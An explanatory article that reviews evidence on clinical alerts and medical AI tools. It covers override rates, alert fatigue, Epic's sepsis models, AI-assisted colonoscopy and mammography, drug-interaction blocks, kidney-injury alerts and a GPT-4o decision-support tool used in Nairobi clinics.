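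### Why an override rate does not measure error

An override rate of 95% would be alarming if most of the alerts were right. To check, experts have to judge each alert against the patient's chart. This is slow, so studies use small samples.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared as text on the ordering screen, and doctors could ignore them without clicking anything. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the charts and considered only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) relevant to the patient. They judged the doctor's response appropriate in 353 cases (92.4%), nearly always because the doctor had ignored an irrelevant alert.

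That 92.4% does not show that the doctors were paying attention, because a doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have been right in 354 of the 382 cases, or 92.7%. The 28 relevant alerts are more informative. Doctors heeded 13 of them and wrongly overrode 15. They also wrongly followed eight irrelevant alerts.

The Seoul figures cover only 20 kinds of the hospital's alerts, which the researchers chose because doctors often overrode them. The reviewers disagreed fairly often about what the doctor should have done. Their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and they settled their differences by discussion.

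Park and colleagues also found that the log was a poor record of overrides. In the log, doctors had changed or cancelled the order after 182 of the alerts, but in many of these cases the charts recorded a new order for the same drug and patient within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides brought the rate in the sample to 92.9%, which means that at least 155 of the 182 alerts were overridden. An earlier study by the same group, which used only the log, had put the hospital's override rate at 61.9%. The choice of alerts and a new drug database may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that relies on its log could greatly overestimate how often doctors follow advice.

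Some kinds of alert with low override rates are the ones that doctors most often override wrongly. At two hospitals in Riyadh, doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million drug alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, had two pharmacists judge 307 of these overrides against the patients' records. The last column below is the override rate for each kind of alert multiplied by the share of sampled overrides that the pharmacists considered wrong.

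| Alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Estimated share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg allergy | 64% | 38 of 40 | 3% |
| Duplicate drug | 95% | 32 of 37 | 13% |
| Drug interaction | 97% | 31 of 37 | 16% |
| "New drug allergy" | 49% | 16 of 37 | 28% |
| Drug allergy | 91% | 23 of 37 | 34% |

Doctors overrode about half of the "new drug allergy" alerts and nearly all of the duplicate-drug alerts, but they were about twice as likely to be wrong when an allergy alert appeared. A safety team that ranked alerts by override rate would have looked at duplicates first. The estimates are rough because there were only about 37 cases of each kind, but the difference between them is large.

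Duplicate-drug alerts made up four fifths of all alerts in Riyadh, and doctors understandably dismissed them. A doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, for example, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could flag as duplicates.

The pharmacists approved 79.5% of the overrides they examined. But the sample included similar numbers of most kinds of alert, so it gave rare kinds too much weight. Weighting each kind by how often doctors overrode it raises the approved share to about 87%.

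Alsaidan and colleagues also cite an American study of hospital inpatients, in which clinicians overrode about 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts, and reviewers judged 60% of those overrides appropriate. On these figures, clinicians wrongly overrode about 29% of the American alerts, compared with about 13% in Riyadh, although the override rate in Riyadh was much higher. A hospital therefore can't use its override rate to compare itself with others. The reviewers in the two studies used different criteria, so the figures don't prove that the Saudi doctors were more careful.

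An inappropriate override does not always harm the patient. The patient may tolerate the drug despite a recorded allergy, or a pharmacist may stop the order later. Neither the Seoul nor the Riyadh study measured how many patients were harmed.

### Does seeing more alerts make people ignore them?

Doctors who override many irrelevant alerts may be using good judgement rather than suffering from alert fatigue. To show fatigue, a study has to find that exposure to alerts changes how people respond to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two ways this could happen. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort and miss useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it before. A hospital should remove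 uninformative alerts or lighten the work if the cause is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

The records came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York, who received nearly 1.6 million alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and the typical clinician accepted about 19% of these reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder was a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year.

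Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were not measurably less likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also did not find desensitisation. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance did not steadily decline after an initial peak.

These results support the theory that repeated reminders overload clinicians, but ignoring reminders could also cause the repeats. A reminder about an overdue flu vaccine is likely to come back if nobody acts on it, so a clinician who ignores reminders, for whatever reason, would see more of them per visit and more repeats. The study compared clinicians with one another rather than changing how many reminders they received, so it can't separate these explanations. It also found that, after adjustment, clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which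 doesn't fit a simple overload theory.

The finding about workload is also weaker than it sounds. Ancker and colleagues measured visits per year, but someone who works two days a week may have few visits a year and still be rushed on both days. A study of alert fatigue under pressure would need to compare busy hours with quiet ones. For drug alerts, the records could show little about fatigue because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had little room to fall. Even nurse practitioners, who accepted about four times as large a share as doctors, accepted only 0.9%.

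Other research on exposure to alerts has had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitisation would predict. They also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that users overrode.

The Seoul study adds a little evidence that doctors had stopped reading the alerts. According to the log, doctors initially kept the order after 200 alerts and changed it after 182. The reviewers found 14 relevant alerts in each group (7% and 7.7%). If doctors had been reading the alerts and judging them well, they should have changed orders more often after relevant alerts than after irrelevant ones. With only 28 relevant alerts, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

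People can also dismiss an alert that is too new to have caused fatigue. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an interruptive alert that several committees had reviewed before its launch. It fired 1,866 times in five days, users dismissed it 91% of the time, and the organisation removed it within ten days. Years of other alerts may have taught these users to click quickly, but they complained about this one and suspected it was broken, so they had evidently noticed it. Poor alerts can therefore produce high override rates without fatigue. Field trials that change the alerts give a better test of how much fatigue adds to override rates.

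### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American maker of health record software, released a model that gave each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. The model scored 0.63, whereas Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce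 Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures imply that it flagged about 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to assess roughly 6,900 patients to find about 840 with sepsis, and the model would still have missed about 1,700 other patients with sepsis.

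The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The original model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may give the doctor no new information.

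The model had therefore performed poorly at Michigan before the pandemic changed the patients it was scoring. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

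Much of that increase came from a change in who was in hospital. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share of patients with an alert would still have risen to about 14%. But the number of alerts rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day, so nurses had more alerts to deal with despite having fewer patients.

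The counts don't show that the model had become less accurate. In the first wave, more than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients needed intensive care or died, so many of the additional alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and it may not have suited patients with a virus. Michigan had reason to pause the alerts even if they were accurate, because nurses could not keep up with them.

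### How the revised model performs

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four health systems, including Michigan. The software calculated scores from both versions for the same patients, which makes this the fairest comparison. Version 2 did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

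Two studies ran version 2 with its scores hidden from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits and stays at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, where staff had trained the model on local patients. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, which used the model without local adjustment.

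| Model and setting | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 33% | 12% |
| Original, four health systems | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, same four health systems | 60% | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 11% |
| Version 2, Tufts Medicine | 62% | 14.5% |

The 60% figures match because the researchers set each site's threshold to catch that share of cases. Version 2 is clearly better than the original, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, largely because the condition is uncommon.

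The table makes version 2 look somewhat more sensitive than it is. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the four-system study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% to 54% of cases rather than 60%. No model can do much to predict sepsis in a patient who arrives with it, but the absence of an alert might still reassure a nurse.

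The definition of sepsis also affects how many alerts count as false. Dutta and colleagues compared three standard definitions and found sepsis in 2.9% of visits and stays using a broader definition and 1.2% using a narrower one. At the threshold shown in the table, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the broader definition and 6.8% by the narrower one, although the area under the curve was higher with the narrower definition. A nurse whose patient has a serious infection that falls just short of the definition may find the alert useful even though it counts as false in the study.

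Nurses also receive a series of alerts from the model, but most studies judge it by each patient's highest score. At Tufts, the area under the curve was 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues used that score, but 0.62 when they tested each hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. In the hourly test, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting the model for several hours after each one. In the four-system study, an eight-hour mute would have removed a large share of the alerts, but most of the rest would still have been false. In the Tufts data, muting reduced the area under the curve to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alert can trigger a mute that blocks a correct alert a few hours later, when the patient is about to develop sepsis. If so, muting alerts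 to reduce fatigue can cause missing outputs. A locally adjusted model might do better, but a hospital should check whether muting would block correct alerts before it mutes any.

None of these studies can show whether version 2 saves lives. They followed it for two to about 17 months, so they provide little evidence of how well it will work after several years. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

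### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Most alert logs can't show whether clinicians have lost the ability to work without software, because the software is always on. A colonoscopy study in Poland came closer to testing this. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They used it for only some examinations, depending on the date, so the same doctors still did the rest without it.

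Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

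The result fits Bainbridge's prediction that people get worse at a task they share with a machine. But the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The patients before and after were different people, and no one repeated the examinations to establish how many adenomas the doctors had missed. The centres were also busier in the second period, when they carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas.

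Even if the AI tool caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They were experienced, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. To tell lost skill from a change of habit, researchers could show doctors recorded examinations with known polyps before and after the tool's introduction, and track where they look. Doctors at centres that did not adopt the tool would need to take the same test, to rule out other changes over the same period.

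The study is still a reason for concern, at least about experienced doctors, because it measured real examinations and the decline was large.

### How false alerts hide a broken one

Frequent false alerts can hide a malfunction that produces more of them. If a fault made every alert from one rule false, and users had previously overridden 20% of those alerts, the override rate might jump to nearly 100%, and anyone watching it would investigate. Mayo's reminder about medicines already had an override rate of 99%, so the same fault could raise it by only one percentage point. Users would also notice little difference, because they were already closing the window almost every time.

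Users' comments on alert overrides have exposed faults at other hospitals, but constant alerts discourage people from writing them. Doctors in Riyadh typed a comment for about 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters, such as a row of Cs. When they had to choose a reason from a menu, they selected "no overridden reason selected" for 38% of overrides. A doctor who had spotted a broken rule could have reported it in a comment, but someone would have had to find it among thousands of others.

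A hospital can also come to accept override rates it would once have treated as a fault. The organisation that removed its new alert within ten days did so when users were dismissing it 91% of the time. Mayo's eight steady alerts had an average override rate of 95%, yet they stayed in use throughout the six months that Al Wahsh and colleagues examined. Committees and users were paying attention to the new alert, whereas the older ones had become routine.

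Records alone seldom show why clinicians respond to alerts as they do. At Mayo, the graph showed when and where the isolation alert surged, but the researchers learned only from interviews that nurses considered it someone else's job. In Seoul, the reviewers could tell from a chart that a doctor had ordered the same drug again, but not whether the doctor had thought about the warning before doing so. A dismissed sepsis alert leaves the same log entry whether the nurse examined the patient and found nothing wrong or closed the alert without reading it.

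## Field trials of alerts, forced stops and AI second readers

Researchers can only find out whether patients do better with a more insistent alert, or with none, by varying the alert and following the patients. The main field trials differ in how much authority they give the software. The software can block an order, give advice that clinicians can ignore, send its alerts to a nurse for screening, or decide how many people look at an image.

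### Blocking a dangerous prescription

In August 2006 Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of an alert about the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the two drugs in the hypothetical case of the woman with a urinary infection. The case for stopping a doctor is stronger for this interaction than for most. Strom called it "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system and medical school.

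The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to one of two groups. When clinicians in the first group ordered both drugs for the same patient, a pharmacist warned them about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice. In the second group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. Strom called this a "nearly hard stop".

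Clinicians gave up the order after 111 of 194 near-blocks (57%) and 20 of 148 ordinary warnings (14%). The difference also helps explain why clinicians override warnings in general. If doctors who saw the ordinary warning had ignored it only because their patients needed both drugs, a more awkward procedure should not have changed so many decisions. Many of them were probably just sticking with a decision they had already made.

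After six months the university's ethics board stopped the trial. Four patients in the near-block group had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

The block caused these delays by working as intended. Its rule checked only for the two drug names, not whether the patient needed both drugs. Some patients do, including some people with HIV, and about 300 patients a year received both at Penn's hospitals. An ordinary warning rarely delays their treatment because doctors ignore it, but a block delays it more often the more effectively it stops orders. The trial's measure of success could not reveal this problem, because it counted any order that the clinician did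 not repeat within ten minutes, even if the patient needed the drug.

If clinicians had heeded the near-block only as often as the ordinary warning, they would have dropped about 26 orders rather than 111. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 extra orders and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 extra orders stopped. Because the trial mainly measured prescribing, it cannot show whether the block prevented enough serious bleeds to justify the delays.

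A faulty rule would also do more damage as a near-block than as a warning. If clinicians responded to false alerts as they did to the alerts in the trial, 100 mistaken near-blocks would stop 57 legitimate orders, compared with 14 for 100 mistaken warnings. Doctors might push harder for a drug that was obviously safe, so the real gap could be smaller.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a milder alert for warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert, but it did not block the order. It worked no better than a commercial alert that required no response. The two trials used different drug pairs, but together they suggest that an alert has to obstruct the order, not just require a response, to change what doctors prescribe.

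Most alerts have a better record than the near-block. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those with data on patient outcomes reported a benefit. One exception was an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics around heart surgery. Surgical wound infections rose after it was introduced, so better compliance with the alert was again a poor guide to how patients fared.

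### Advising and leaving the decision alone

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms, and hospital staff record it in fewer than half of the patients who have it, so an alert seems likely to help. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested one on 6,030 inpatients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

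The software checked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. When someone opened the record of a patient who met the criteria, the computer randomly assigned that patient to an alert group or a usual-care group. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared every time a doctor or other prescriber opened the record. It included an option to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of low-risk tests. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that prescriber for 48 hours. In the usual-care group, the software logged the same alerts but did not display them.

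Prescribers noticed the pop-up. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% and 63%, respectively. But patients in the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

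At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the usual-care group (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was lower with alerts (7.9%) than without (9.0%). Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients in each group died.

Three facts suggest that the harm could be real. Wilson and colleagues planned to compare the hospitals before alerts began at either of the two where harm appeared. The usual-care group's death rate was not unusually low, because 8.6% of similar patients had also died at these hospitals two years before the trial. Adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and other characteristics reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase.

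The case against blaming the alert for the deaths is at least as strong. The team had planned to compare individual hospitals, but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, and six hospitals can be grouped in many ways. The team also looked for a mechanism, but could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the seniority of the person who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. The alert changed care so little that it is unlikely to have nearly doubled mortality, and chance probably accounts for at least part of the increase.

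Wilson and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how strong this finding is. They call it hypothesis-generating and say it would be premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which the ethics boards relied on when they waived consent, "proved incorrect". The more cautious statement fits the data better. Even so, an unconfirmed signal of this size is a reason to stop assuming informational alerts are harmless.

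The null result may be because the pop-up gave no advice specific to the patient, such as which drug to stop. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 2,208 adults of an alert combined with a set of recommended care measures. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but the patients' kidneys recovered no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no lower mortality with alerts, although kidney injury worsened in fewer patients. Kidney injury has many causes and few proven treatments, so an alert might save few lives even if everyone followed it.

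### Nurses who screen the alerts

At Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital and insurance group, specially trained nurses working remotely reviewed an algorithm's alerts before ward staff saw them. The algorithm combined each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses to estimate the risk of deterioration. Gabriel Escobar's team evaluated the programme in 2020. Patients whom the algorithm identified as at risk were less likely to die within 30 days when the programme was running, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, a British study of a simpler deterioration score.

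The hospitals adopted the programme one after another, so researchers could compare high-risk patients at hospitals that already had it with similar patients at hospitals that were still waiting. This staggered design is better than comparing the years before and after, because a general improvement in hospital care would affect both groups, but it is weaker than assigning individual patients at random. A hospital that starts such a programme also trains staff and agrees on how to respond at the same time. The lower mortality is therefore an effect of the whole programme, and nobody can tell how much of it came from the nurses' screening.

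Kaiser's algorithm produced 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, less than a third of the rate at which the original Epic sepsis model flagged patients before the pandemic. At Kaiser's rate, a hospital with 500 patients would get 14 alerts a day, which would take a nurse seven hours to review if each one took half an hour.

The main cost is staff. Patients also deteriorate at night, so a nurse has to be available at all hours, and one round-the-clock post takes more than four full-time employees. At a small hospital, these nurses would spend most of their shifts waiting. A large group like Kaiser can have the same nurses cover several hospitals, which makes the arrangement much easier for it than for an independent community hospital.

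At Stanford Hospital, the deterioration alert went directly to the patient's nurse and physician, who then had to meet and work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the hospital chose a threshold at which about 20% of alerts were correct and the model caught about 20% of deteriorating patients. The nurse and physician would therefore meet about five times to find one patient who was about to deteriorate. A remote nurse who screened the alerts first could spare them some of those meetings, but might also dismiss a correct alert.

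Screening nurses see only the patients the software selects, so they cannot tell when an individual alert is missing. But they are more likely than ward staff to notice that alerts have stopped altogether. At 2.8 alerts per 100 patients, a 25-bed ward would get fewer than one a day, while a team that normally handled 14 a day would probably wonder why it had received none.

### Deciding who reads a mammogram

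In the Swedish breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to a group in which AI software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the software gave the radiologists decision support as they read. Radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests, but the risk score determined whether an examination got a second reader.

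*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves an average of about 1.1, so only about one woman in eight would have had a second reader.

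Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. The expert panel behind the European position paper was reassured that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening appointments, is a better test because it includes cancers that the radiologists missed. If losing the second reading had mattered, interval cancers should have become more common.

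In results from the MASAI trial published in 2026, interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show only that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. MASAI is good evidence that this software, used in this way, can replace much of the second reading without more missed cancers. It is weaker evidence that the software reduces missed cancers, and it has not shown fewer deaths from breast cancer.

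The scoring rule adds a risk that double reading does not have. If the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, it removes the second radiologist and also reassures the first. In a study of Norwegian screening records, about 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). MASAI's rule would have sent those women to a single reader. Some of the cancers may have been invisible at the time, so a second reader might not have found them.

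The Norwegian researchers also compared two versions of the software. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. This improvement shows that a software update can change which women get a second reader. A bad update could do so too, and the radiologist would see nothing unusual in the score or the image.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD used AI as a third reader. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this arrangement superior to conventional reading. It saves no reading time, because both radiologists still read every mammogram. But if the AI fails silently, each woman still has the two independent human readings she would have had without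 the AI.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one radiologist misses 25% of cancers and two together miss 15%. If the software began giving every cancer a low score, the miss rate under MASAI's arrangement would be at least 25%, and higher if the low scores made radiologists less careful. With AI as a blinded third reader, it would be 15%.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most patients. These officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and usually work without a doctor in the room. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model that Penda gave them. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

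The new version ran automatically whenever an officer finished one part of the record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell marked a moderate concern, which the officer could open or ignore. A serious concern triggered a red pop-up, which the officer had to acknowledge before continuing. The officer could then change the plan or leave it as it was.

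Penda added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick also partly solves the problem of missing outputs, because a missing tick shows that no check took place. It cannot help when the model runs normally but approves a dangerous plan.

The tool was supposed to interrupt officers only for serious concerns, but interruptions were common. The share of visits that produced an initial red response fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as officers learning from the tool, but some officers may instead have learned to write notes that avoided red responses.

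The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and officers in each clinic were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, rated 5,666 of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with AI Consult. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-authored it.

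These error rates are hard to translate into harm. By the study's figures, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet most patients said they felt better, so many of the errors probably made little difference to them.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with more emphasis on patients. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

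After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, though the result was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw difference was in the opposite direction, so neither result is strong evidence on its own. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller benefit is possible.

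Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's notes more highly, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, but officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended. If some officers in the control group had used AI Consult the week before, they may have kept what they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

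Individual patients may still have benefited. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to find a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Cases like this are too rare to change the average in a trial of fewer than 10,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

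### Freedom to refuse, on paper and in practice

In both Penda studies, officers could always reject the AI's advice, but in the first they were under pressure to accept it. During the first month, officers with AI Consult left a serious concern unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts. Managers then began to coach officers individually and tell each one how they ranked against colleagues on the share of visits "left in red" (with a serious concern unresolved), and that share fell substantially.

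The pressure made sense because most of the advice was good. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. An officer who correctly refused all the unsafe advice would sometimes end a visit in red and rank below a colleague who accepted everything. Managers could avoid this by checking a sample of refusals and counting only the wrong ones.

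In the later trial, nobody offered officers incentives to follow the tool. They followed the red-alert advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions justified in only 284 cases. These totals don't show whether officers were more likely to reject the 42 pieces of bad advice than the good advice, but they suggest that letting clinicians reject advice protects patients only if clinicians can tell when it is bad.

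The main trials compare as follows:

| Design | Interruption | Freedom to refuse | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-block on two drugs (Strom's team) | Stopped every order for the pair | Only by an awkward procedure | Four delayed treatments, no reported injury |
| Kidney pop-up (Wilson and colleagues) | Each time a prescriber opened the record, with 48-hour pauses | Complete | No overall difference, but more deaths at two hospitals |
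| Alerts screened by nurses (Kaiser Permanente) | 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day before screening | Remote nurses could dismiss an alert before it reached the ward | Lower 30-day mortality with the whole programme |
| AI triage of mammograms (MASAI) | Advice came as part of the reading | Radiologists decided on recall, but the score decided who got a second reader | More cancers found, interval cancers no more common |
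| Language model with red alerts (Agweyu and colleagues) | A pop-up for each serious concern | Complete | No significant difference in treatment failure |

Differences between the illnesses studied may partly explain why screening by nurses and AI triage look better in the table than advice on a clinician's screen. Doctors can treat early breast cancer much more effectively than many kidney injuries, so MASAI would probably look better than the kidney trial even if their designs were equally good. A fair comparison would test two designs on the same condition, for instance by sending half of a hospital's deterioration alerts to a remote nurse and half directly to the ward.

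Alerts, forced stops and AI second readers differ in what happens when the software is wrong. A false kidney alert takes a click to dismiss, but a false near-block delays treatment until someone gets past it. A wrong mammogram score can remove a human check without anyone deciding to remove it.

### Trials of systems that work

All these results come from software that people were monitoring closely. Penda's managers could see more than 8,000 model responses a day and reviewed every reported injury. When they shadowed officers, they found that heavy use had slowed the tool so much that its advice arrived too late to be useful. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. During the later trial, a configuration error gave some control-group officers access to AI Consult in 45 consultations, and staff quickly found and fixed it. A clinic using the same tool without a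 research team might not notice either problem for months.

Strom's team likewise found four delays among the Pennsylvania near-block's 194 alerts because they were looking for unintended effects. In ordinary use, each delay would have looked like a single late prescription, and the hospital might have kept the block because it reduced dangerous orders so well.

Trials can also leave failures out of their results. In the kidney study, an upgrade to the record system stopped the alerts for two weeks, and Wilson and colleagues excluded the patients enrolled during that period. This was reasonable for testing whether the alert worked, but those two weeks might have been the most informative part of the trial for a hospital that wants to know what happens when an alert disappears.

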